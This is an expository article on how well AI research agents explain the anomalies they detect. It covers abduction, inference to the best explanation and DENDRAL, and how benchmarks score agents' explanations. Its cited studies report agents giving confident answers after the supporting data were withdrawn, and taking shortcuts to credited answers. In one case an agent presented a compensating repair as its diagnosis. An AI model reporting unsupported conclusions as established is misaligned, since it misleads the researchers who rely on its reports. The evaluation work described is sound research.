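# How Well AI Research Agents Explain the Anomalies They Detect

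## Detecting an anomaly and explaining it are different tasks

An AI research agent is a computer program that does parts of scientific or technical work largely on its own. It searches the literature, writes and runs analysis code, in some cases directs experiments, and reports its findings. The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. The model works in a loop. It writes an instruction, ordinary software executes the instruction and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next instruction. The software and prompts that organize this loop are called the agent's scaffold. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that such systems can split a goal into smaller tasks, choose tools, inspect intermediate results, identify errors and change the plan.

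Much of research consists of noticing that a result is off and then finding out why, and an agent can succeed at the first and fail at the second. Suppose a retailer runs a program every night that adds up the sales records of its forty shops. From 3 March, the totals are about five percent below the forecast. An agent monitoring the totals correctly raises an alarm but wrongly reports that customers are buying less. Customers are buying as much as before. An engineer updated the program on 2 March, and the new version discards any record whose time stamp lacks a time zone, so the totals no longer include sales from two shops whose tills leave it out.

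The low total is an anomaly, an observation that differs from what is expected under an accepted theory, a baseline or normal operation. Detection means correctly reporting that an anomaly is present, without claiming why. The root cause is the fault or process that started the chain of events, in this case the update. The missing records are a later link in that chain, so an agent that reported only "records are missing" would be correct but would not have found the root cause. The mechanism is the set of processes and interactions that produce the observation, and the conditions under which they operate. Here, the update lowers the total only where tills leave out the time zone, so it would not affect the total of a retailer with newer tills. An explanation names a cause and, if it is complete, gives the mechanism that leads from the cause to the anomaly.

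### What each task requires

To raise the alarm, the agent needs a forecast and a tolerance. If the forecast for a Tuesday is one million euros and ordinary Tuesdays fall within two percent of it, then 950,000 euros is out of range. The calculation uses no information about tills, customers or software, so the alarm would be just as correct if a flood had closed two shops. A system can therefore detect anomalies very well and still have low explanation accuracy given detection, which is the share of correctly detected anomalies whose cause it also names correctly.

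An explanation takes more. For every cause under consideration the agent needs a model of what the data would look like if that cause were at work. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the difference plain. Write x for the night's total. Detection depends on P(x | normal), the probability of such a total when everything is working as usual; if that is very small, the alarm is justified. Explanation depends on a comparison of candidate causes H₁, H₂ and so on, where for each of them

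P(Hᵢ | x) is proportional to P(x | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ).

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability of the total if Hᵢ is true. The second, the prior, is the probability of Hᵢ before anyone saw the total. A five percent fall in demand and the loss of two average shops' records make a total of 950,000 euros about equally likely. The likelihoods therefore cancel, and an agent that looks only at totals must rely on the priors, which strongly favor a dip in demand, a frequent event, over an obscure fault in the handling of time stamps. Sales by shop would distinguish the two explanations, because a slump would slightly reduce sales at all forty shops, while the update would remove all recorded sales from two.

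A cause is identifiable when the available observations and experiments can, in principle, distinguish it from every rival cause. The update is not identifiable from the nightly totals alone. Shop-level figures distinguish it from falling demand, but not from a broken network line to the same two shops. Ruling that out requires looking at the discarded records.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) recounts a famous case from astronomy with the same structure. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit they had predicted using Newton's theory of gravitation and the assumption that the solar system had no further planets. To detect the anomaly, they only had to compare the predicted orbit with the measured one. The mismatch showed that at least one of these premises was false, but not which one. John Couch Adams and Urbain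 Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet to explain the anomaly, and for that they also had to know how an unseen body would disturb Uranus. Observers found the planet, Neptune, soon afterward.

### Peirce's schema

Philosophers call the step from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it abduction. The word comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who worked on the subject for more than fifty years and gave the inference a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out in full. It has two premises and a conclusion:

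1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If a hypothesis A were true, C "would be a matter of course".
3. Hence "there is reason to suspect that A is true".

In the retailer's case, C is the low total. If customers were buying less, a low total would be a matter of course, so the agent has reason to suspect that they are. But the argument works equally well if A is the update, the flood or the broken network line. Because it supports each of these rival explanations, it cannot establish any one of them.

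Strengthening the third line to "A is true" commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the fallacy with this argument: everything that was in the bag is white; these balls are white; therefore these balls were in the bag. Both premises can be true even if the balls came from somewhere else. Peirce avoided the fallacy by wording his conclusion cautiously. He left the rest of the inquiry to deduction, which derives testable consequences from the hypothesis, and induction, which evaluates the hypothesis by how many of those consequences hold up. If demand had fallen generally, sales should be down in most of the forty shops. The agent in the example ended its inquiry after the abduction, without checking whether they were.

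Peirce also held that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas, but his schema doesn't show how it introduces them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so anyone using the schema must have thought of A beforehand. Frankfurt considered reading the schema instead as a filter that picks out the hypotheses worth testing from those someone has already thought of. He rejected that reading too, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, so the filter would let nearly everything through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests, by contrast, that perhaps only a handful of hypotheses will pass if "a matter of course" means that A explains C satisfactorily, and does not merely entail it.

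Explaining an anomaly involves generating hypotheses and selecting among them. Peirce used "abduction" mainly for the first task, while most philosophers now use it for the second. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, found that some researchers test whether a model can pick the best explanation from a fixed list, others test whether it can write one from scratch, and both groups call what they test abduction. The survey proposes treating the two tasks as successive stages of one process. This sense of the word is the most useful for anomalies, because a wrong explanation can come from either stage. The retailer's agent may never have generated the hypothesis of a faulty update, or it may have generated it and ranked it below falling demand. In the first case, a better ranking method would not have helped.

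### Inference to the best explanation

The standard account of the second stage is called inference to the best explanation. In its textbook form, the rule is to infer that the candidate explanation that best explains the evidence is true. *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) adds that the candidates must compete with one another and that the best of them must be good enough. The second condition allows for cases in which scientists consider the available hypotheses and accept none, as they sometimes do.

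Lipton takes the "best" explanation to be the loveliest, meaning the one that would provide the most understanding if it were correct, and proposes that scientists treat loveliness as a sign that an explanation is likely to be true. If "best" simply meant "likeliest", the rule would amount to inferring whatever is most probably true, which gives scientists no guidance. An explanation can also be likely without being lovely, as when someone says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", which is very likely correct but explains almost nothing. Lipton's marks of a lovely explanation include scope, precision, simplicity, the unification of apparently unrelated phenomena, and information about the underlying mechanism. He concedes that philosophers have no agreed analysis of simplicity or unification, and that it is unclear why the hypothesis offering the deepest understanding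 should also be the one most likely to be true. This matters for any system that writes fluent explanations, because a false account can be simple, broad in scope and detailed about mechanism.

Lipton's account of contrast is more tractable. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and a good answer cites a cause that made the difference between the two. Lipton's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who was looking for the cause of childbed fever, an often fatal disease of new mothers. Semmelweis had many hypotheses, including overcrowding, poor diet and "epidemic influences" in the surrounding districts. Then he noticed that nearly all the cases came from one of the hospital's two maternity wards. He could reject any hypothesis that did not mark a difference between the wards, even if it was logically compatible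 with the deaths. One difference was that medical students came to the first ward straight from performing autopsies. When Semmelweis had them disinfect their hands, the hypothesis that they were carrying infection also explained the contrast between cases before and after the measure. For the retailer, the corresponding question is why two particular shops fell silent while thirty-eight did not, which falling demand does not explain.

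### The best of a bad lot

In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised an objection to the rule that applies directly to agents. The rule selects the best hypothesis that somebody has proposed. If the true one is not among those proposed, even a careful comparison yields only "the best of a bad lot". Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, reconstructs the argument from two premises. Scientists can reliably rank the theories they have generated, but they have no reason to suppose that their way of generating theories tends to include a true one. If both premises hold, scientists never have good reason to believe their top-ranked theory. Lipton compares believing it to expecting a runner to win Olympic gold merely because nobody else in Britain runs the mile faster.

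In 1859 Leverrier, who had already explained an anomaly in the orbit of Uranus, attributed one in the orbit of Mercury to unseen matter close to the sun. Astronomers went on to look for this matter as a planet, which they called Vulcan. The anomaly was real, but Vulcan did not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the orbit in 1915, and nobody could have listed that theory as a candidate explanation in 1859.

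Lipton has two replies. One is that a scientist can always compare a hypothesis with its negation. One of the two must be true, so that lot cannot be bad. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers that a bare negation generally explains nothing. "It is not the case that customers are buying less" predicts no particular total, so "customers are buying less" wins the comparison automatically, even though it is false. Adding "none of the above" to a longer list has the same problem.

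Lipton's other reply is more ambitious. He argues that scientists rank new theories using background theories they already accept, and if those were badly wrong, the rankings would be unreliable. So if the rankings are reliable, the background theories must be at least roughly true. But those theories were themselves chosen through earlier rankings, so true theories must have been among the candidates quite often, and the second premise of the objection contradicts the first. Dellsén objects that this argument uses "reliable ranking" in two senses. It may mean ranking theories by how well the evidence supports them. Scientists can plausibly do that, but evidence can mislead, so the background theories may still be false. Or it may mean ranking theories by their closeness to the truth, which nobody can do directly. For decades after Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift, for example, the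 evidence favoured the view that continents do not move. It is hard to see how Lipton's argument survives once the two senses are separated.

Changing the rule is more promising. One revision, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, weakens the conclusion to match the premise. If one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, we may infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are. This inference is safe but often too weak to act on. Lipton remarks that a doctor deciding whether to give a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than any other drug. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, instead limits when the rule can be used. Before applying it, one must have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which people can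 usually form only late in an inquiry.

Davey's condition applies well to the retailer's case. An engineer who has a log of every change to the program and a list of the machines it depends on has reason to think the true cause is among the candidates. An agent that has seen only forty nightly totals has no such reason, so it should offer falling demand as a possible explanation to check.

### DENDRAL

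In the mid-1960s, a Stanford University project called DENDRAL began generating the candidates systematically in one narrow field, the structure of organic molecules. It produced what King calls the world's first expert system, a program that reaches specialist performance by combining explicit knowledge of a field with search. The program used a compound's formula and mass spectrum, both supplied by a chemist, to work out the molecule's structure. A mass spectrum records the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into inside an instrument. The formula alone seldom settles the structure. C₂H₆O fits both ethanol and dimethyl ether, and the number of possibilities grows enormously for larger molecules.

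In the procedure Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum describe in *Heuristic DENDRAL*, the program first uses rules of thumb to infer constraints from the data. It then systematically generates structures within those constraints and its theory of chemical stability, excludes those inconsistent with the data, and lists the rest as candidate explanations. The team also proved mathematically that the structure generator omits no possible structure and produces none twice, which answers van Fraassen's objection within DENDRAL's field. The program could still miss the true structure if a constraint or a piece of the built-in chemistry was wrong, but a chemist could look up the rule responsible.

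People supplied the chemistry. Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg note in *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL* that the task required using a scientific theory, not forming one. They began a second program, Meta-DENDRAL, to study how a machine might form a theory.

Unlike DENDRAL, a language model can propose causes for a drifting sales total as readily as for an odd spectrum. But it writes its candidates as text, without an explicit generator or a proof that the list is complete. If a faulty update caused the drift but is missing from the list, ranking the other candidates will not reveal the omission.

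## How a proposed explanation is scored

To measure how often a system explains anomalies correctly, evaluators have to decide which anomalies to count and how to judge whether an explanation is correct. Either choice can change which system scores highest.

### Which anomalies to count

Explanation accuracy given detection is a conditional probability:

P(correct cause | correct detection) = anomalies detected and correctly explained ÷ anomalies detected

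False alarms don't enter into it, since they have no anomaly to explain. Suppose two systems face the same 200 anomalies.

| | Detected | Correctly explained | Share of all 200 | Share of those detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 160 | 64 | 32% | 40% |
| System B | 100 | 60 | 30% | 60% |

The overall share is the detection rate multiplied by the conditional rate, which gives 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 for A and 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 for B. A leads slightly only because it detects more, and its explanations look much worse than B's.

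B's higher conditional rate doesn't show that B explains anomalies better, because each system's rate covers only the anomalies that system detected. Suppose 100 of the 200 anomalies are glaring and easy to explain, and the other 100 are faint and hard to explain. B detected only the glaring ones and explained 60 of them correctly. A detected all the glaring ones and 60 faint ones, and it correctly explained 62 of the glaring ones and 2 of the faint ones. On the 100 anomalies that both systems detected, A is right 62 percent of the time and B 60 percent. A's conditional rate is lower only because A also detected hard cases that B missed. A system could also raise its conditional rate by not reporting anomalies whose cause wasn't obvious.

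Evaluators can remove this selection problem by giving every system the same flagged anomalies and asking only for the cause. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose faults in cloud software, criticizes evaluations that run detection and fault analysis as one pipeline, because they leave no way to examine the reasoning in isolation. Using the same anomalies gives every system's score the same denominator, but the score no longer measures detection, so evaluators have to report the detection rate separately.

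The flag should describe the anomaly without revealing its cause. One earlier diagnostic agent received alerts that named the type of fault. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a comparison of such agents, withheld that information because it would reveal the answer. The retailer's flag should likewise report that totals have been five percent low since 3 March, but omit that records are missing. The order of the alarms can also mislead. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) points out that detection delays differ between sensors, so a sensor that reacts abruptly to a spreading fault may trigger an alarm before the sensor where the fault began.

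A common set also lets evaluators tell whether a system failed to generate the right explanation or failed to select it. In one system that *Free to Look, Free to Reason* tested, a program listed at most 15 candidates and a language model ranked them. The list contained the root cause in only 57.8 percent of cases, so perfect ranking could not have raised accuracy above that figure.

### Matching a label

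The simplest rule compares the cause the system names with a known label. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the label. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer may fail an exact match just because the list of accepted wordings omits it. The rule also accepts lucky guesses. With five possible causes, random guessing is right a fifth of the time, and always naming the most frequent cause does better.

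Labels that name only the faulty component are especially easy to match. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) examined public datasets of faults in software built from many small services. In most cases, the faulty service also showed the most prominent symptom, so a system could find it by simple correlation.

A stricter rule requires an explanation to name both the component and the type of failure. "The nightly program" would earn nothing, while "the nightly program discards records without a time zone" would earn full credit. With ten components and six types of failure, the chance of guessing correctly at random falls from one in ten to one in sixty. A system can still guess better than chance if it knows how each component usually fails. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent for diagnosing faults in large computing infrastructure,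 does not count an answer as an exact diagnosis if it only restates the symptoms or names the affected component. By that standard, the agent found the exact cause in 45 percent of scored investigations. It pointed in a useful direction in 60 percent, which a more lenient grader might have reported as its accuracy.

Even a demanding label gives little evidence of how the system arrived at it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The problem called for a derivation, but a model took the sixth root, tested odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until one product matched. Of the answers credited as correct, a judge program classed between 8.2 and 44.1 percent as shortcuts of this general kind, depending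 on the model.

Whether a shortcut matters depends on the purpose of the test. It doesn't matter to someone who only needs the six primes. One shortcut is more serious for explanations. The model recalls a plausible answer and checks that it fits the given facts, but never rules out the alternatives. It then treats the answer as true, whereas Peirce's schema concludes only that there is reason to suspect it is true.

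### Changing the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, devised a direct test of whether an agent's answer comes from the data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. A simple statistic computed from the supplied files settles each question. Zhang and Li then edited the files in three ways:

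- A null edit shuffles the cells and genes and renames identifiers, which leaves the supported answer unchanged.
- A withdrawal removes the evidence that decides the question.
- A reversal makes the data support a different option.

The researchers recomputed the statistic on every edited file to confirm the edit's effect, then ran the same agents with the same prompt on each version. One question asks which gene identifies endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon, and the correct option is PECAM1. One edit, the withdrawal, deletes PECAM1 from the data. Another, the reversal, swaps its values with those of PAX7, which is also an answer option. After the withdrawal, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 reported that PECAM1 was not in the gene list. It still answered PECAM1 as "the only option left", and received full marks under the benchmark's scoring rule.

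Agents running three Claude models averaged 95 percent on the original data and 83 percent with no data. After withdrawal, they still received 77 percent of full credit. The agent said that the question could not be answered from the data in only 35 percent of those runs, and in 84 percent of these it still gave the original answer. After reversal, the agent switched to the new answer supported by the evidence in 61 percent of runs and kept the old one in 30 percent. Chance variation doesn't explain the changes in answers, because answers after a null edit matched the originals 98 percent of the time, as often as two runs on unedited data matched each other.

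Zhang and Li combine the tests into a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy. A correct answer counts only if the agent also changes that answer or flags the gap when the evidence is withdrawn, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. On this measure, the Claude agents' average falls from 95 to 41 percent.

| Agent's model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after withdrawal | Followed reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
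|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku, the least accurate model, has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it often changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't say that evidence was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure that requires agents to say so, every agent scores between 17 and 28 percent.

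Prior knowledge is the most likely reason the agents kept their answers when the evidence was reversed. On ten questions about named genes, Zhang and Li replaced the names with meaningless codes throughout the data and the text. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 percent, close to chance, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but familiar names had interfered with it.

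Keeping an answer that the data contradict is sometimes reasonable. A biologist may suspect a mislabeled file when it contradicts well-established findings, but most of the runs that kept the old answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. The sample is also small. For Opus 5.5, the 95 percent interval for following a reversal runs from 39 to 80 percent. The questions did not ask for the causes of anomalies, so the 41 percent figure does not estimate explanation accuracy, though an agent that lets expectation override its data is poorly equipped to explain an anomaly.

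### Following the causal path

Graders can also check whether the agent traced the events that lead from the cause to the anomaly. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) plant faults in data pipelines, so they know which tables each fault passes through. In their worked example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when it should show $127 million. An exchange-rate table supplies the previous day's rates, and the error spreads through a payments table and a revenue table to the dashboard.

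Two agents correctly name the exchange-rate table. One inspected the rates and the payments and traced the connection between them. The other read only the dashboard figure and a build log, then guessed. The grader calculates evidence recall, which is the share of the accepted path that an agent inspected. The first agent's recall is 1 and the second's is ⅓. The grader classes a correct answer as unsupported if its recall is below ½. On average, 18 percent of the correct answers from seven commercial models were unsupported.

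An agent could reach full recall by opening every table in the system, so Kwok and colleagues also report evidence precision, the share of inspected items that lie on the path. Neither number measures whether the agent used what it opened. The scores may also understate an agent's work, because the grader recognizes only one path and may not give full credit to an agent that establishes the fault by another valid route. Grading a path written in the agent's report would be an even weaker test, since anyone with a diagram of the pipeline can write a plausible path without checking it.

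### Testing predictions

An explanation that includes a mechanism implies what should happen under conditions that nobody has yet observed. For example, the retailer could set the tills in the two silent shops to write a time zone. If the update is the cause, the nightly total should return to about one million euros, but if demand has fallen or a network line is broken, it should stay near 950,000. A grader can compare each system's forecast with the outcome without interpreting any wording. The benchmark MechHypoBench includes a prediction-based metric.

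A wrong explanation can pass such a test if the competing hypotheses predict the same result under the chosen condition. If nobody touches the tills, for example, all three hypotheses predict another low total, and so does a program that repeats yesterday's figure.

A sound analysis can also score zero. Zhang and Li ran their agents on four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark built on synthetic genetic data. In one, the agents had to estimate the difference between two groups of samples. The reversal swapped the groups, which changed the true difference from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87 and −1.87, so its answer changed as it should, but both estimates fell outside the tolerance and the grader gave each a zero. Zhang and Li suggest also checking whether an answer changes correctly when the data change, which would credit this run for responding to the evidence.

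### Judges and faulty answer keys

A human expert or a model judge, meaning a language model used for grading, must read free-text explanations to score them. Model judges can recognize a correct cause in unexpected words, but they can also defer to the answer key they are given. Zhang and Li gave two model judges the question, the original key and a condensed record of each run, without mentioning that the data might have been edited. They then compared the scores of runs that followed a reversal in the data with the scores of runs that did not. The probability that a judge scored the run that followed the data higher, counting ties as half, was 0.12 for Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.6-Sol, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. When Zhang and Li added an instruction that matching the key was not enough, the probabilities rose to 0.83 and 0.73.

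A judge program can miss shortcuts even without an answer key to bias it. The one that Ren and colleagues used was given only the problem and the solution, and it caught 61 percent of the shortcuts that human experts had identified. Their published shares are therefore probably too low.

Keys can be wrong as well. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a preprint led by researchers at Yale, re-examined 250 answers by GPT-5.6-Sol that the graders of four physics benchmarks had marked wrong. Physicists assigned each case to one of three sources of error:

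| Source of the error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 | 57.2% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 38.0% |
| Model was wrong | 12 | 4.8% |

One problem is to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. The model's answer, P/(3√6), equals the key's √6P/18, but the grader compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit. In another problem, the key gives −√2 for a ratio that cannot be negative; the correct value is 2 − √2. A third problem is to find an electron's time of flight, but it includes neither a distance nor a speed.

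After the correction, the model's average score on one benchmark, PHYBench, rose from 26.5 to 90.2 percent, though on 87 questions instead of 100, because the physicists dropped the faulty ones. For these four benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only rejected answers, so they could not find wrong answers that a grader had accepted. When two reviewers examined the same case, they disagreed 28.6 percent of the time, and a third review settled those cases.

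Researchers who score explanations should ask where the answer key came from. Experimenters who plant a fault know its cause, but a key that records what an engineer or scientist concluded at the time may be wrong. If it is, a system that finds the true cause will be marked wrong.

### Causes that the evidence cannot separate

Scoring against a key with one answer assumes that the evidence points to one cause. Suppose the update and a broken network line fit all the available figures equally well and were equally likely beforehand. Whichever one a system names, it will be right half the time on average. A system can score high on such cases only by luck, and a low score is due to the ambiguous data.

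*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by scoring sets of hypotheses. It uses small invented tasks for which a program can list the admissible set, meaning every hypothesis consistent with the observations. In one type of task, the model learns which parts of a network respond when one part is disturbed, and it proposes causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose that disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes only C, and disturbing C changes nothing else. Two graphs fit: the chain A → B → C, and the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C.

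Three measures describe a list of proposals. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, uniqueness is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal, and recovery is the share of the admissible set that the model found. A model that proposes the simple chain twice would get full marks from a grader that required only one consistent answer, but on these measures it scores 100 percent for validity and 50 percent for both uniqueness and recovery.

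The strongest models of 2025 found nearly every graph when the admissible sets were small. With 160 admissible graphs and 160 proposals, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 proposed only valid graphs but found just 71, 72 and 58 percent of the set, respectively. Drawing 160 times uniformly at random from the same set would find about 63 percent on average, and the models could also consult their earlier proposals.

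Chen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to repetition. If a model proposes hypothesis h with probability p(h) on each independent draw, the chance that it appears at least once in N draws is

1 − (1 − p(h))^N.

A hypothesis with a probability of one in ten thousand has a 1.6 percent chance of appearing in 160 draws. More draws help little when a few other hypotheses have nearly all the probability. In a test of three models on a harder type of problem, tripling the number of proposals did not reliably improve recovery.

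Researchers can seldom list the whole admissible set. Chen and colleagues did so in one small case involving six yeast genes, using measurements of which single and double deletions kill the cell. The set shrank as they added measurements, and one double deletion shrank it far more than the others. That measurement is a discriminating experiment, a test whose result depends on which cause is true. When causes are not identifiable, a fair grader could accept any admissible cause, or give full credit only to a system that names the rival causes and the experiment that would distinguish them.

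*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), which uses records of real software failures, estimates afterward which failed diagnoses were unavoidable. A second agent receives the correct answer and searches for evidence that leads to it. If no accessible source contains such evidence, the failed diagnosis is attributed to ambiguous data. Otherwise, it is attributed to a gap in reasoning. This method undercounts ambiguity, because an agent that knows the answer can assemble a chain of evidence that would not have singled out that answer for an agent that didn't know it.

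### Abstention and confidence

Sometimes the best available answer is that the cause is unknown. Under right-or-wrong grading that answer earns zero, so a system always does at least as well by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". It proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A system that is right with probability p can then expect

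p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the retailer's agent is 60 percent sure that demand has fallen, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for saying so, and it should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same guess would be worth 0.6.

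Giving agents a way to abstain can reduce unsupported answers. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents never chose it on intact data and chose it in 57 percent of runs after withdrawal. The credit for unsupported answers fell from 77 to 31 percent. After a reversal, the agents chose the option in only 6 percent of runs, which is appropriate because the data then support an answer. When Ren and colleagues told a model to abstain if it had no valid derivation, its abstentions on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 0 to 27.3 percent and its accuracy fell from 50.6 to 37.3 percent. Accuracy counting only soundly derived answers fell less, from 41.2 to 35.2 percent, so the instruction removed some good answers along with the guesses. A report of accuracy should therefore also state how many cases the system declined.

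A system can attach a probability to its explanation instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the explanation is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Suppose three systems each explain ten anomalies and get six right.

| Stated probability | Calculation | Brier score |
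|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 every time | (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 when right, 0.2 when wrong | (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 | 0.022 |

The first system does worse than one that states a confidence of 0.5 every time, which always scores 0.25. The second system's average confidence matches its accuracy, but only the third system's confidence separates its good explanations from its bad ones. If an explanation is correct with probability p and the system states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q = p, so overstating confidence makes the expected score worse.

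A good Brier score doesn't imply good explanations, though. A system that is right one time in ten and always states a confidence of 0.1 scores 0.09, so evaluators also need to know its accuracy. In Zhang and Li's experiment, the Claude agents' average stated confidence was 90 percent on the original data, 69 percent after withdrawal and 77 percent after reversal. If every run on reversed data had stated 77 percent, and the 61 percent of runs that followed the evidence were counted as correct, the Brier score would have been 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50 percent.

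## Experiments with planted faults in invented systems

Experimenters know the cause of a fault most reliably when they planted it themselves. If they also invented the system, an agent cannot recall the answer from its training text. And if they can simulate every possible fault, they can calculate which causes the evidence can distinguish. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, November 2026) took this approach with agents that had to find and repair a hidden fault in simulated organisms.

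### The synthetic organisms

Each organism is a small computer model of gene regulation. It has 20 genes, three external signals that act on some of the genes, and three phenotypes, which are measurable traits with invented names such as "adaptation-score". A gene's activity lies between 0 and 1. The program repeatedly updates the activity sᵢ of each gene i from the activity of the others:

sᵢ ← σ(β(Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ + cᵢ + bᵢ)) + εᵢ

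The weight wᵢⱼ is positive if gene j activates gene i and negative if it inhibits it. The term cᵢ adds the effect of any active signals, bᵢ is the gene's own tendency to be on or off, and εᵢ is a little random noise. The S-shaped function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how steep the S is. When the activities settle, the program computes the phenotypes from them.

The researchers then plant one fault by locking a gene high or low, or by leaving a signal permanently on. With 20 genes and three signals, there are 43 possible faults (20 × 2 + 3), so a blind guess is right about 2 percent of the time. Every planted fault pushes at least one phenotype out of its healthy range, and at least one intervention on a single gene or signal can correct it.

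An agent can run up to 31 experiments. It can block a gene (set its activity to zero), boost it to the maximum, dampen it partway, or switch on a signal, and then it reads the three phenotypes. Blocking every gene once and switching on every signal would use 23 experiments and leave eight for follow-up.

The agent first explores, then predicts the outcomes of two interventions it has not tried, then commits to one diagnosis, and only then may attempt a repair, called a rescue. This order stops an agent from trying repairs until one works and then presenting that repair as its diagnosis. A diagnosis earns full credit for the right target and the right type of fault, and half credit for the right target alone. The rescue score is the share of abnormal phenotypes that return to their healthy range. A program does all the scoring, without a model judge.

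### Repair without diagnosis

Gogleva and colleagues ran seven language models on 20 organisms of medium difficulty.

| Agent's model | Prediction | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 79% | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 7.5% | 10% |
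| No intervention | – | – | 15% |

Opus 4.6 rescued all 20 organisms but diagnosed only 55 percent of them, and Sonnet 4.6 rescued all 20 and diagnosed 35 percent. The rescue score is higher than the diagnosis score in every row, but the difference is not meaningful for GPT-4o, whose repairs scored worse than doing nothing. Doing nothing can count as a rescue because, in three of the organisms, the abnormal phenotype is so close to the healthy range that noise alone can move it into that range. The sample is small, and the 95 percent interval for Opus's diagnosis score runs from 31 to 79 percent, but even the upper end is well below its 100 percent rescue score.

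The gap remained after the team corrected a scoring error. The original program gave credit for every phenotype inside its healthy range, including those that had never left it, so an agent that did nothing to an organism with one abnormal phenotype out of three scored two thirds. After a reviewer noticed the error, the team recomputed the rescue scores, which fell most for the weakest agents.

*LUCA* (2026), the paper by Gogleva, Charman and colleagues on the simulation environment, reproduces a session in which Opus 4.6 repaired an easy organism despite misdiagnosing its fault. The model first blocked the genes in groups of five, found that two of the four groups shifted the abnormal phenotype, and then tested single genes. After 21 experiments it committed to the diagnosis that gene G012 was locked high. It then blocked G012, and every phenotype returned to its healthy range. The real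 fault was that a different gene, G018, was locked low, and blocking G012 had compensated for it.

The instructions may have encouraged this mistake. They include a correct tip that if a gene is locked high, blocking it should reduce an overactive phenotype. An agent that reads the tip backward would conclude that a gene was locked high because blocking it reduced the phenotype. That doesn't follow, because many genes influence each phenotype, and blocking a healthy one can also reduce it.

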